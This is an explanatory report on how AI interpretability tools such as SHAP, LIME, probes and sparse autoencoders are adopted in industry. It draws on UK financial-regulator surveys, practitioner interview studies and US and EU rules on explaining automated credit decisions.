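# How AI interpretability tools are adopted in industry, and who develops them

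## What are interpretability tools, and what counts as adopting one?

Interpretability tools are methods and software for studying why an AI model produces its outputs and what its internal parts represent. Some are easy to run, such as a free Python package that lists the facts behind a credit score. Others are research code for reading and changing the numbers inside a chatbot while it writes an answer.

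People need such tools because modern AI systems learn from data instead of following rules written by developers. MYCIN, a research system from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used rules its makers had written, so it could print the rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network instead has parameters (billions of them in a large language model), which software adjusts during training until the outputs fit the training data. Even the developers cannot tell what the network has learned just by reading them.

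Interpretability research has grown quickly. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading language-processing conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. It is harder to establish how much of this work reaches ordinary companies, and who builds and pays for it. People disagree about whether demand appears only after the tools mature, and whether universities and nonprofits do much of the development work. To check either claim, we first need to define what counts as a tool and what counts as adoption.

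### Two families of tools

Developers first built explanation tools for predictive models, which take facts about a case and return a score or a category, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient has a given disease. The tools explain a single prediction or the model's overall behavior, usually to a data scientist, an auditor or a customer. The most popular ones change the inputs, record how the output changes, and use the pattern to work out which inputs mattered. Because these tools don't need access to the model's internals, a company can use them on almost any model it can run, including one bought from a vendor.

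The other family of tools works on the internals of large neural networks. As a network processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which these tools read or alter. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious work of this kind, tries to reverse-engineer the network's computations, roughly as an engineer might take apart a program without its source code. All of this requires access to the activations, which a model's developer has but outsiders have only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A business that rents a closed chatbot generally has no such access.

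The families overlap, since some explanation tools also use a network's internals. The distinction still matters for adoption because the families differ greatly in how many potential users they have. For example, any bank with a credit model could start using an explanation tool right away.

### Five methods

Feature attribution, the main method among explanation tools, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. For example, if a bank's model scores a loan applicant at 580 when the average applicant scores 650, an attribution might explain the 70-point gap as 50 points lost to existing debts and 30 to a short time in the current job, with 10 gained from a good income. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME builds a simple model that approximates the real one for cases close to this applicant, and reads the contributions from the simple model. SHAP uses a game theory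 formula for dividing a joint payoff among players, and averages how much each input changes the score across the possible combinations of the other inputs. The contributions describe only the model, so a large contribution from debts does not show that debts make this person a worse borrower.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. For example, the developer of a pharmacy chain's website chatbot could collect questions about ordinary doses and questions about how to poison a relative, record the activations for each, and train a probe to distinguish the two groups. The probe can then score new messages. This takes little extra computation because the chatbot already computes the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the chatbot uses that information.

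A developer has to know what to look for before training a probe, but not before training a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features that people can often name. For example, a customer's message about a late parcel might produce thousands of activations that mean nothing to a human reader, and the autoencoder might rewrite them as a strong "complaint" feature, a weaker "delivery" feature and a trace of "sarcasm." People or other models label each feature afterward by examining the texts that activate it, and these labels can be wrong.

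Circuit analysis traces how parts of a network act on one another to produce an output. When a chatbot is asked for the capital of Japan, for example, one part of the network may represent Japan, another may represent capital cities, and a later part may combine them into "Tokyo." Researchers test such an account by interfering with the parts it describes. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026) gives the example of a language model that sorts a list. If researchers have correctly found the component that compares items, tampering with it should make two chosen items swap places without changing the model's unrelated behavior.

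Steering changes a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. A shop that finds its support chatbot too curt could record activations from curt and friendly replies, subtract the curt from the friendly, and add some of the difference each time the chatbot answers. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the shop can turn the effect up, down or off. The shop could also just write "be friendly" in the chatbot's instructions, so steering has to work better than plain instructions to be worth using.

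### Who uses the tools, and to decide what

Model developers decide what to train on, what to repair and what to release. An analysis that traces a bad answer to particular training examples lets them remove those examples. One that locates an unwanted behavior inside the network may let them suppress it without retraining the whole model.

Companies that deploy their own or someone else's models decide when to rely on an output. Orgad and colleagues split this group into engineers who debug failures in one application, domain experts (such as clinicians) who check a model's reasoning against their own, and end users who accept or override a result. A radiologist, for instance, needs to know whether a suggested diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, which a map of the most influential pixels may not show.

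Auditors and regulators decide whether a system complies with a rule or standard. They mostly assess the whole system, so an explanation of one prediction is of limited help to them. They also need evidence they can follow without being specialists in neural networks.

Scientists study a model to learn about the world, and they have to decide whether it has picked up something true that people had missed. In the best-known case, researchers analyzed the internals of AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human, and extracted concepts that were new to human players and that grandmasters could learn. The company Goodfire identified biologically meaningful structure in Evo 2, a model built by the Arc Institute. Users like these aren't trying to fix a product or comply with a rule, so they may value a tool that a bank would find useless.

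### Four stages of adoption

Adoption means use of a tool outside interpretability research, and it has four stages: the tool is known, tried, used routinely, and able to change a decision. Most of the available evidence concerns only one stage and is easily mistaken for evidence of a later one.

Suppose a data scientist at a lender writes a conference paper that mentions the SHAP package among related methods. The citation shows that someone at the lender knows of the tool, but it is weak evidence for anything further, even within research. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers and found that language-processing researchers outside interpretability often cite interpretability work. Many new methods build on its findings, but the most influential papers outside the field cite those findings without being driven by them. In an accompanying survey of 138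 researchers and practitioners, 133 called interpretability work important, but 31% thought it unimportant for the engineering of large language models, the subfield closest to building products.

If a lender's servers rebuild every night and install SHAP each time, they add 365 downloads a year, even if nobody looks at a single chart. ClickHouse, a database company, publishes a dashboard built from the logs of Python's main package index. Its *shap* page showed 7.5 million downloads in a month and 301 million in total in a snapshot from about 2025. But the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate." Local caches lower them, copies of the index can push them either way, and some people inflate them with scripts.

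*PyPI in the face*, a 2025 talk by Estève, a developer of open-source Python software, shows how much download counts can differ from the number of users. The machine-learning package scikit-learn had around 100 million downloads a month, while its website had 1.2 million visitors. On one day in May 2025, more than half of its downloads went to machines running Amazon's version of Linux, which points to automated jobs in the cloud. Scikit-learn also appears to have more downloads than joblib, a package it needs to run, and Estève can only guess why. The SHAP figure therefore suggests that a lot of software includes SHAP, but it does not show even roughly how many people read the explanations.

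A pilot is better evidence of adoption. If four analysts at the lender spend three months applying SHAP to one loan product, the company has put real effort into trying the tool, though it may still drop it. *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (Fichman and Kemerer, 1999) calls the distance between acquiring a technology and deploying it an "assimilation gap." It reports a significant gap for each of the three kinds of software technology studied, and a very wide one for computer-aided software engineering tools, which many firms acquired but far fewer used. Fichman and Kemerer expect wide gaps where a technology is hard to learn, as interpretability methods seem to be. *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners at one large technology company, who had nearly identical difficulties with these methods whatever their task.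 Even the self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates." The study covers only one company, though one where we would expect adoption to be easy.

At the third stage, the lender runs SHAP on every refused application and files the result. Evidence of this kind of routine use tends to appear in unexpected places. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks a team at Google in its acknowledgements for adding probes to production deployments of Gemini, the company's main AI model. This is good evidence that the tool is used outside research, but it doesn't show what happens when a probe raises an alarm.

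In the last stage, the tool changes what the company does. The lender sees from the filed charts that its credit model relies heavily on applicants' postcodes, and stops using postcodes. This stage is the hardest for outsiders to observe, because a company has few reasons to publish what happened.

Orgad and colleagues apply a similar test to research. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, where actions are human decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise." Finding the postcode problem is an insight, removing the postcodes is an action, and fairer lending is a goal outside the field. How actionable a paper is depends on how concrete its proposed action is and how much evidence it offers that the action works. A remark that some finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

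The definition is strict where it should be, but its last condition is hard to verify, because the lender might have dropped postcodes anyway, after a complaint or a change of management. Being actionable also differs from being adopted. Researchers can fully meet the definition by proposing a way to edit a model and showing that it works, before any company has tried it. A lender can also use SHAP routinely and file its charts for years without any of them changing a decision. Some researchers reject this standard for much of their work, arguing that nobody can yet predict which basic research will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept the value of such work and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible.

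### Technology push and demand pull

Economists have two standard explanations for why a new technology spreads. In technology push, a technical advance comes first and people then find uses for it. For example, a research group publishes a method such as SHAP, and companies work out what to do with it. In demand pull, a need comes first and prompts people to develop the technology. For example, a lender that must justify its refusals looks for a way to explain them, and researchers or vendors develop one because they see a potential customer.

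In practice, demand-pull and technology-push reinforce each other. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, cites a study of the chemical industry in which breakthroughs enlarged the market, and the larger market then led to many smaller improvements. Studies have reached different conclusions about which force is stronger. Hötte's own analysis of 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 found support for push but not for pull as a driver of growth and innovation, while an earlier study of business cycles found that output drove innovation and found no effect in the reverse direction. Hötte relies on patents, which record inventions better than their spread among users, so the result is only a loose guide to adoption.

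For interpretability, both accounts can fit the same sequence of events. If a bank starts using an explanation tool the year after its release, the tool may have created the demand, or the bank may have wanted one for a decade and had nothing to buy. Telling these apart requires evidence of demand from before the tool worked well, such as a legal duty to give reasons, a budget with nothing suitable to spend it on, or a substitute built in-house.

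## How much do ordinary companies use explanation tools, and for what?

In UK finance, most companies that use AI also use explanation tools, and SHAP is one of the most popular. Evidence from other industries comes mainly from interviews, which suggest that around 2020 engineers mostly used the tools to check their own models, often without guidance, and that use has since become more routine. Researchers have repeatedly found that people misread the tools' results. Working through what SHAP calculates makes it easier to see why.

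### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses a game theory formula called the Shapley value, with the model's inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff they share.

Suppose a lender's model uses only two inputs, income and debt, to predict the risk that an applicant will default. With neither known, the predicted risk is 20%, the average for all applicants. Knowing one applicant's income alone raises it to 30%, knowing their debt alone raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 60%. SHAP divides the 40-point rise between income and debt.

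One way to do this is to reveal the inputs one at a time and note how far each moves the prediction, but the result depends on the order. Debt adds 20 points if it is revealed before income and 30 points if it is revealed after. There is no good reason to prefer either order, so SHAP takes the average.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 10 points | 30 points | 40 points |
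| Debt first, then income | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Average (the SHAP result) | 15 points | 25 points | 40 points |

The same rule works for any number of inputs. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The square brackets hold the change in the prediction when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. In the loan example, income comes either first or after debt, and each case has a weight of one half. Income's value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15 points.

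SHAP's contributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point, which LIME does not guarantee. This property, called completeness, is a large part of SHAP's appeal because it lets a lender account for the whole score.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP software usually fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions. The lender has to choose those applicants, and comparing someone with all past applicants will give different contributions from comparing them only with those it approved. Each extra input also doubles the number of groups of inputs to consider, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups. The software therefore estimates the contributions from a sample of groups, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model, such as those made of decision trees.

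Even a correct SHAP result is easy to misread. In the loan example, income alone adds 10 points and debt alone adds 20, but together they add 40. The extra 10 points appear only when the model has both facts, perhaps because it treats a large debt as riskier for someone on a low income. SHAP gives half of those points to each input, but the final figures of 15 for income and 25 for debt don't show this split.

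The figure for debt compares the estimated risk when the debt is known with the estimate when it isn't, so it doesn't mean that paying off the debt would lower the applicant's risk by 25 points. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the outcome.

### Around 2020, engineers were the main audience

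To find out how companies used explanations, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organizations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Around twenty of the interviews were with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools.

These data scientists already had uses in mind for the tools. Most struggled to work out why a model performed badly on certain cases. One had a model with 60 inputs and suspected that five might do just as well. Several worried that the data a model received after launch would drift away from its training data, and one organization wanted to know whether the inputs that drifted were also the ones the model relied on. Companies whose models affected the public wanted reasons they could give to customers who complained. In finance, the data scientists had to get each model past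 an internal audit, and they hoped to show the auditors that small changes to an input did not cause large changes in the output. Fiddler Labs, a startup that sells explanation software, led these interviews and had an interest in finding unmet needs, but the needs are specific enough to be believable.

The other thirty or so people, from about twenty organizations, described how their organizations had used explanations. Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples, six of which used feature attribution. In five of the eight, the explanations were for machine-learning engineers, who checked whether the inputs that mattered most made sense. The other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none of the eight were for the borrowers or patients whose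 cases the models dealt with.

Organizations had several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. The explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern in its data. Engineers want to find such patterns, but seeing them would only confuse customers. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could have leaked private information about the training data. Many organizations also had no clear idea why they wanted explanations. One research scientist described senior managers promoting them heavily, and some organizations treated them as a formality.

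Organizations judged their explanations for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators by completeness. SHAP meets this criterion by design, and meeting it does not show that a loan officer understood the chart or made a better decision because of it.

Most of these twenty organizations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies and promotes good practice in AI, and only about half were for-profit. The evidence about ordinary companies therefore comes from perhaps ten organizations, all likely to be more interested in the subject than most. The interviews are useful evidence of what interested companies did with explanations, but not of how many companies used them.

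A second interview study from the same year, *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), has a similar limitation. The researchers interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies in fields including banking, healthcare, social media and manufacturing. They started with industry contacts who had experience with interpretability or had to communicate their models' results to others, then asked those contacts to suggest more people. This is a sensible way to learn how practitioners do interpretability work, but it leaves out companies where nobody does it.

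Hong and colleagues found that much interpretability work happens between people, often colleagues in different roles who compare their own understanding of a problem with the model's behavior. At a bank, for example, a data scientist might show a credit officer which inputs drove a score, and the officer might object that one of them should not matter. Such conversations helped colleagues trust each other as well as the model. Explanation tools can inform these conversations, but the tools available in 2020 mostly produced charts for one person to read alone.

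### Use has become more routine since 2023

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of what has changed. It reviews 161 studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, on responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, safety and other concerns as well as explanations. The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people working in industry, so they excluded papers that just presented a new tool.

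In studies published before 2022, individual team members tended to devise their own ways of explaining a model, with little guidance or support from the company. Many participants had never heard of explanation tools, and researchers often had to introduce the tools during the study. Studies published since 2023 describe companies that set explicit goals for explaining their models, audit them internally, and assign people to design explanations. Many participants in the newer studies already used toolkits at work and had adapted them to their own needs. Deng and colleagues cite seven studies for the earlier description of explanation work and seven for the later one.

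There is less evidence on particular tools. Deng and colleagues report that organizations increasingly use AIX360, IBM's free collection of explanation methods, citing two studies. They cite three for SHAP and LIME, including a study of German practitioners by Habiba and colleagues, which found that companies customized the output to highlight what their audience cared about. Customizing a tool takes effort, so it is a better sign of real use than a download or a citation, but three studies are too few to establish how widespread it is. Several other toolkits in the review, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, are mainly for measuring fairness, so growth in their use doesn't necessarily mean that companies explain more predictions.

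Part of the contrast might also come from a change in who researchers interviewed. Companies have created more specialist jobs in responsible AI, and people in these jobs will naturally describe more organized work. One study in the review partly avoids this problem because Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023, when they described a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. This suggests that attitudes did change, although it is not direct evidence about explanation tools.

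Most of the evidence also comes from what people told researchers, not from what researchers saw them do. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work. The geographic range is narrow as well. The United States is the most studied country by either of the two inconsistent figures Deng and colleagues give, about 80% of papers in one passage and 38% in another. About 39% of the papers included participants from the UK or Europe, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

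Smaller companies probably do less than the recent studies suggest, and large technology companies with dedicated teams are a poor guide to what they do. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, practitioners reported that their companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Startups had a particularly hard time. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small businesses and startups saw the value of explaining their models, but the pressure to survive left little room for it.

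### Counting users in UK finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), two UK financial regulators, have surveyed firms about AI several times. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters of the firms used AI. Of those, 81% used at least one method to explain it, and more than half used three or more.

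The most popular methods were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). The Bank uses "feature importance" to mean a general ranking of a model's inputs, which is narrower than Bhatt and colleagues' meaning. The results don't include the exact wording of the question, and it is unclear whether the percentages refer to all firms using AI or only to those using an explanation method. The share of AI-using firms that used SHAP is therefore either 64% or about 52% (64% of the 81% that used an explanation method). That is between 39% and 48% of all 118 firms, or roughly 46 to 57 firms.

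Even by the lower figure, SHAP was in use well beyond research. One likely reason is that these firms often used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and which SHAP has a fast way of explaining. Gradient boosting models typically work on tables of facts about customers or transactions, and they accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than any other type. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, came second with 10%.

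However, the survey counted firms, and a firm may use SHAP on only some of its models. The median respondent had nine uses of AI, and the median large international bank had 49. A bank that ran SHAP on one credit model and explained none of its other 48 systems could still be counted in the 64%. The results also do not show who read the explanations or whether anyone acted on them. They are strong evidence that many firms had tried SHAP, but weaker evidence that they used it routinely.

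Firms could also have the tools without fully understanding their AI. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technologies they used, and 34% a complete one. The Bank attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies, which made up a third of all uses. A firm can run SHAP on a bought model without seeing its internals, but it needs to know what the inputs mean and to run the model many times, and the vendor may not allow either.

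The regulators published a fourth survey in October 2026, also titled *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of its 196 respondents used AI, though the detailed findings mostly rest on the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Legal 500 warns against reading the rise from 75% too literally, because the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. The law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), while the survey was open, that participation was voluntary. Firms that were proud of their AI, or organized enough to describe it, may have been more likely to reply. Answering their own regulators could also have encouraged firms to give flattering answers.

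Neither Legal 500 nor another law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), gives an updated figure for SHAP or any other explanation method. The closest finding is that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to satisfy themselves that systems they had built were sound, but only 24% did so for systems from other companies. For those systems, most relied instead on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

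Generative AI now makes up a much larger share of the AI these firms use, which makes SHAP less useful. Lewis Silkin reports that it accounted for 56% of the systems in the 2026 survey. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses. The two categories are not identical, but the increase is clear. SHAP works best when a model turns a fixed list of inputs into one number, as a credit model does. A chatbot turns a prompt of any length into paragraphs of text, so there is no single score to divide among a short list of inputs. Calculating how much each word of a prompt affected each word of the reply is still possible, but it would take a lot of computation, and the result would be hard for a compliance officer to use.

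In late 2025, the Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers about AI. Several participants said their usual way of checking models would not last as generative AI spread, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). That approach depends on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, and they no longer considered it practical or fully effective for increasingly complex models. Several suggested putting more effort into testing and monitoring whole systems and limiting what they can do. SHAP can therefore remain standard for credit and fraud models while being used for a shrinking share of a bank's AI.

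### People often misread the results

A company can run SHAP on all its models and still draw the wrong conclusions. In a 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists using interpretability tools put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, this led the data scientists to explain away suspicious model behavior that they should have investigated.

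Suppose, for example, that a lender trains a default model on data that includes how often each borrower phoned the company, and that many of the calls took place after the borrower had missed a payment. The lender won't have that information for new applicants, so the model will do much worse in use than it did in testing. A SHAP chart correctly shows that the model relies heavily on the number of calls, which should warn the analyst that something is wrong. But the analyst might reason that people with money troubles call more often, take the chart as support for that explanation, and approve the model.

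Wider use does not seem to have solved this. Deng and colleagues cite four studies published between 2023 and 2025 that found the same misinterpretation and excessive trust. They do not estimate how common these errors are, so we can't say whether most users make them or only a sizable minority.

It is also unclear how much training would help. Deng and colleagues blame a lack of knowledge and of resources for learning, and they report that many studies call for more teaching at university and on the job. Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues also found that even self-described experts at one large technology company struggled with interpretability methods. But some of the research that Hong and colleagues discuss suggests that lack of knowledge is not the only problem. In one study, people using software that supports clinical decisions relied too much on its recommendations over their own expertise.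 Another found that making a model more transparent could make people worse at correcting its mistakes. If explanations make people more likely to trust a model whether or not it is right, teaching them about methods such as Shapley values will solve only part of the problem.

Data scientists and engineers often have no training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to managers, designers or compliance staff, according to several studies in Deng and colleagues' review. A manager deciding whether to launch a model may therefore rely on an explanation from a data scientist who only partly understood the chart.

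Explanations reach customers even less often, although some firms now try to provide them. In October 2026 the FCA published a review of good and bad practice in financial firms' use of AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator was concerned about firms that gave consumers technical explanations they could not understand, or assumed that AI output was clear without testing it. The FCA accepted that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail. It wants consumers to understand when a firm is using AI, what the AI does, what its limits are, and what they can do if something goes wrong, none of which a SHAP chart shows.

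For people who do use the charts, several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend building guidance into the tools. The software would explain what a result measures, what it assumes and when the method is appropriate, and would suggest what to do next. On the loan applicant's chart, this could be a note beside the 25 points for debt, warning that paying off the debt would not necessarily lower the predicted risk by that amount.

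## Does the law create demand for explanations?

The law creates demand for explanations but mostly leaves companies free to choose how to produce them. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and people in the EU can ask for an explanation of some automated decisions. None of the main rules requires SHAP, LIME or any other named method. Companies can often comply with a simple model or careful paperwork, and there is only limited evidence that the rules lead them to use explanation tools.

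| Rule | Who receives the information | What it asks for | Required method | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Refused credit applicants | An explanation: the main reasons | None, but two examples | In force |
| Model risk guidance (US) | The bank and its supervisors | Testing and documentation | None | New version since April 2026, not enforceable |
| GDPR (EU) | People subject to fully automated decisions | An explanation of the logic | None | In force |
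| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | People harmed by certain AI-assisted decisions | An explanation of the decision | None | Applies since August 2026, perhaps to few systems |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Companies using high-risk AI | Output they can interpret, and documentation | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out vague ones. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, points out that a lender can't just cite its internal policy or a failing score.

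The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official interpretation of the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If a model marked someone down mainly for the age of their car, the letter must include this, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

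Regulation B requires an explanation, though it can be very short. Lenders that use AI have had less official guidance on this requirement since May 2025, when the CFPB withdrew dozens of documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular about giving reasons for credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so a lender with a complicated model still owes applicants specific and accurate reasons.

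### From the score to the letter

The loan applicant in the earlier example scored 580, while the average applicant scored 650. Suppose the lender refuses the loan because its pass mark is 615, and that it uses a scorecard, a simple model that awards points for each factor and adds them up.

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other the average for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

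| Factor | This applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 150 | 200 | 155 |
| Time in current job | 180 | 210 | 225 |
| Income | 250 | 240 | 240 |
| Total | 580 | 650 | 620 |

Compared with the average applicant, this one lost 50 points on debts and 30 on time in the job, so the letter would give debts as the main reason. Compared with people who narrowly got a loan, the applicant lost 45 points on time in the job and only 5 on debts, so the letter might not mention debts. Both letters would be accurate, because each would give the main reason the applicant scored lower than the comparison group.

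A lender that uses a scorecard can find the reasons by subtraction. It doesn't need an explanation tool, because SHAP would produce the same figures if it used the same comparison group. The lender does need something like SHAP if it switches to a more complex model, such as gradient boosting, which doesn't give each factor its own points. The lender ranks the inputs by how much they lowered the score, and software turns the top few into phrases for the letter, such as "time in current job". The letter is due within 30 days of a complete application.

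Even if SHAP's arithmetic is correct, the lender still has to choose a comparison group, and that choice can change the main reason, as it did with the scorecard.

Overlapping inputs can also hide a reason. Suppose the model has five measures of debt, such as card balances and monthly repayments, and each takes 10 points off the score. Time in the job takes off 30, recent credit applications 20, a short credit history 15, and the age of the car 12. A letter listing the top four inputs would leave out debt, even though the debt measures together take off 50 points. Grouping the debt measures solves this, but someone has to decide which inputs belong together.

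Lenders sometimes refuse an application for reasons outside the credit model. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns it down, the CFPB requires the stated reasons to come from the officer's review. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, the refusal letter must mention the bankruptcy. In either case, running SHAP on the credit model could produce a believable letter with the wrong reasons.

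### What US supervisors expect from banks

US bank supervisors also publish guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank could suffer from relying on a faulty or misused model. In April 2026 three agencies replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to check that a model's design is sound, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep adequate documentation. For models whose underlying theory a bank can't easily assess, it suggests several options, including explanation tools ("interpretability measures") and comparison with other models.

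The guidance is also a weak source of demand. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the three agencies, also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

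A bank's internal rules can be stricter than its supervisors' guidance. The data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations partly because of internal audits.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company has to explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result, and handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company could show how much the result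 would have changed with different data, which would be closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a SHAP chart.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a 2024 law, also covers decisions in which a person relied on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment. Someone who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could perhaps comply by writing that a model estimated the risk of default, that a loan officer relied on the estimate, and that the applicant's heavy debts were the main concern. The bank might need SHAP to learn that the debts mattered most, but the Act lets it choose how to find this out.

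Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it may not help many people yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change Article 86 but postponed until December 2, 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. It also exempts most systems on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet cover its credit model, and may never cover it without significant design changes. A court or regulator will probably have to settle this.

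Article 13 of the Act is for companies that use AI systems, not for the people whose cases those systems assess. Developers of high-risk AI must supply instructions and make the AI transparent enough for these companies to interpret its output and use it properly. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to credit assessment and the other listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

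The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explanation techniques among the practices that can help with Article 13. This doesn't mean the article requires them, and developers may struggle to tell how much explanation is enough. The experts consulted for *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) found the rules vague and wanted more specific ones for each field.

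### Evidence that rules change practice

Some companies turn to explanation tools because of the law. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems at 11 companies, nine of them German. Four said that legal or regulatory requirements made explanations necessary. Three of them used SHAP or LIME, and the fourth combined explanations with a pilot test.

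Law was only one source of demand, however. Four other participants pointed to clients or business decisions, and some mentioned corporate risk management, internal standards or ethics. These motives are hard to separate, because a client may ask for explanations to satisfy its own regulator, and a company may write its internal standards with the law in mind.

Habiba and colleagues also don't report exactly which laws the four had in mind. One of them worked on demand forecasting, which isn't an obvious target for rules about explaining decisions to the people affected. The AI Act can't have been binding on them yet, because a journal accepted the paper in October 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied. Companies may still have been preparing for it, and Deng and colleagues argue that expecting regulation can push companies to expand their responsible AI work. Habiba and colleagues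 recruited their 14 participants through personal contacts and referrals, so their study shows that legal demand exists but not how common it is.

It also suggests that the people the law is meant to protect may not benefit much. The data scientists sometimes used SHAP and LIME for legal and technical colleagues but had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 participants found it hard to explain models to people without technical training. A legal duty might therefore lead a company to produce a SHAP chart for its lawyers without giving customers anything they can understand.

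Many medical devices need approval before a company can sell them, but it is hard to tell whether this creates demand for explanations. There does not seem to be good data on how many approved AI devices come with explanations, or on whether doctors use them. Article 13 can't have had much effect yet, and its exemption for older systems could delay that effect well beyond 2028. A company that sells the first copy of a scan-reading program in July 2028 could still sell the same version in 2031 without meeting Article 13, though other medical device rules would apply.

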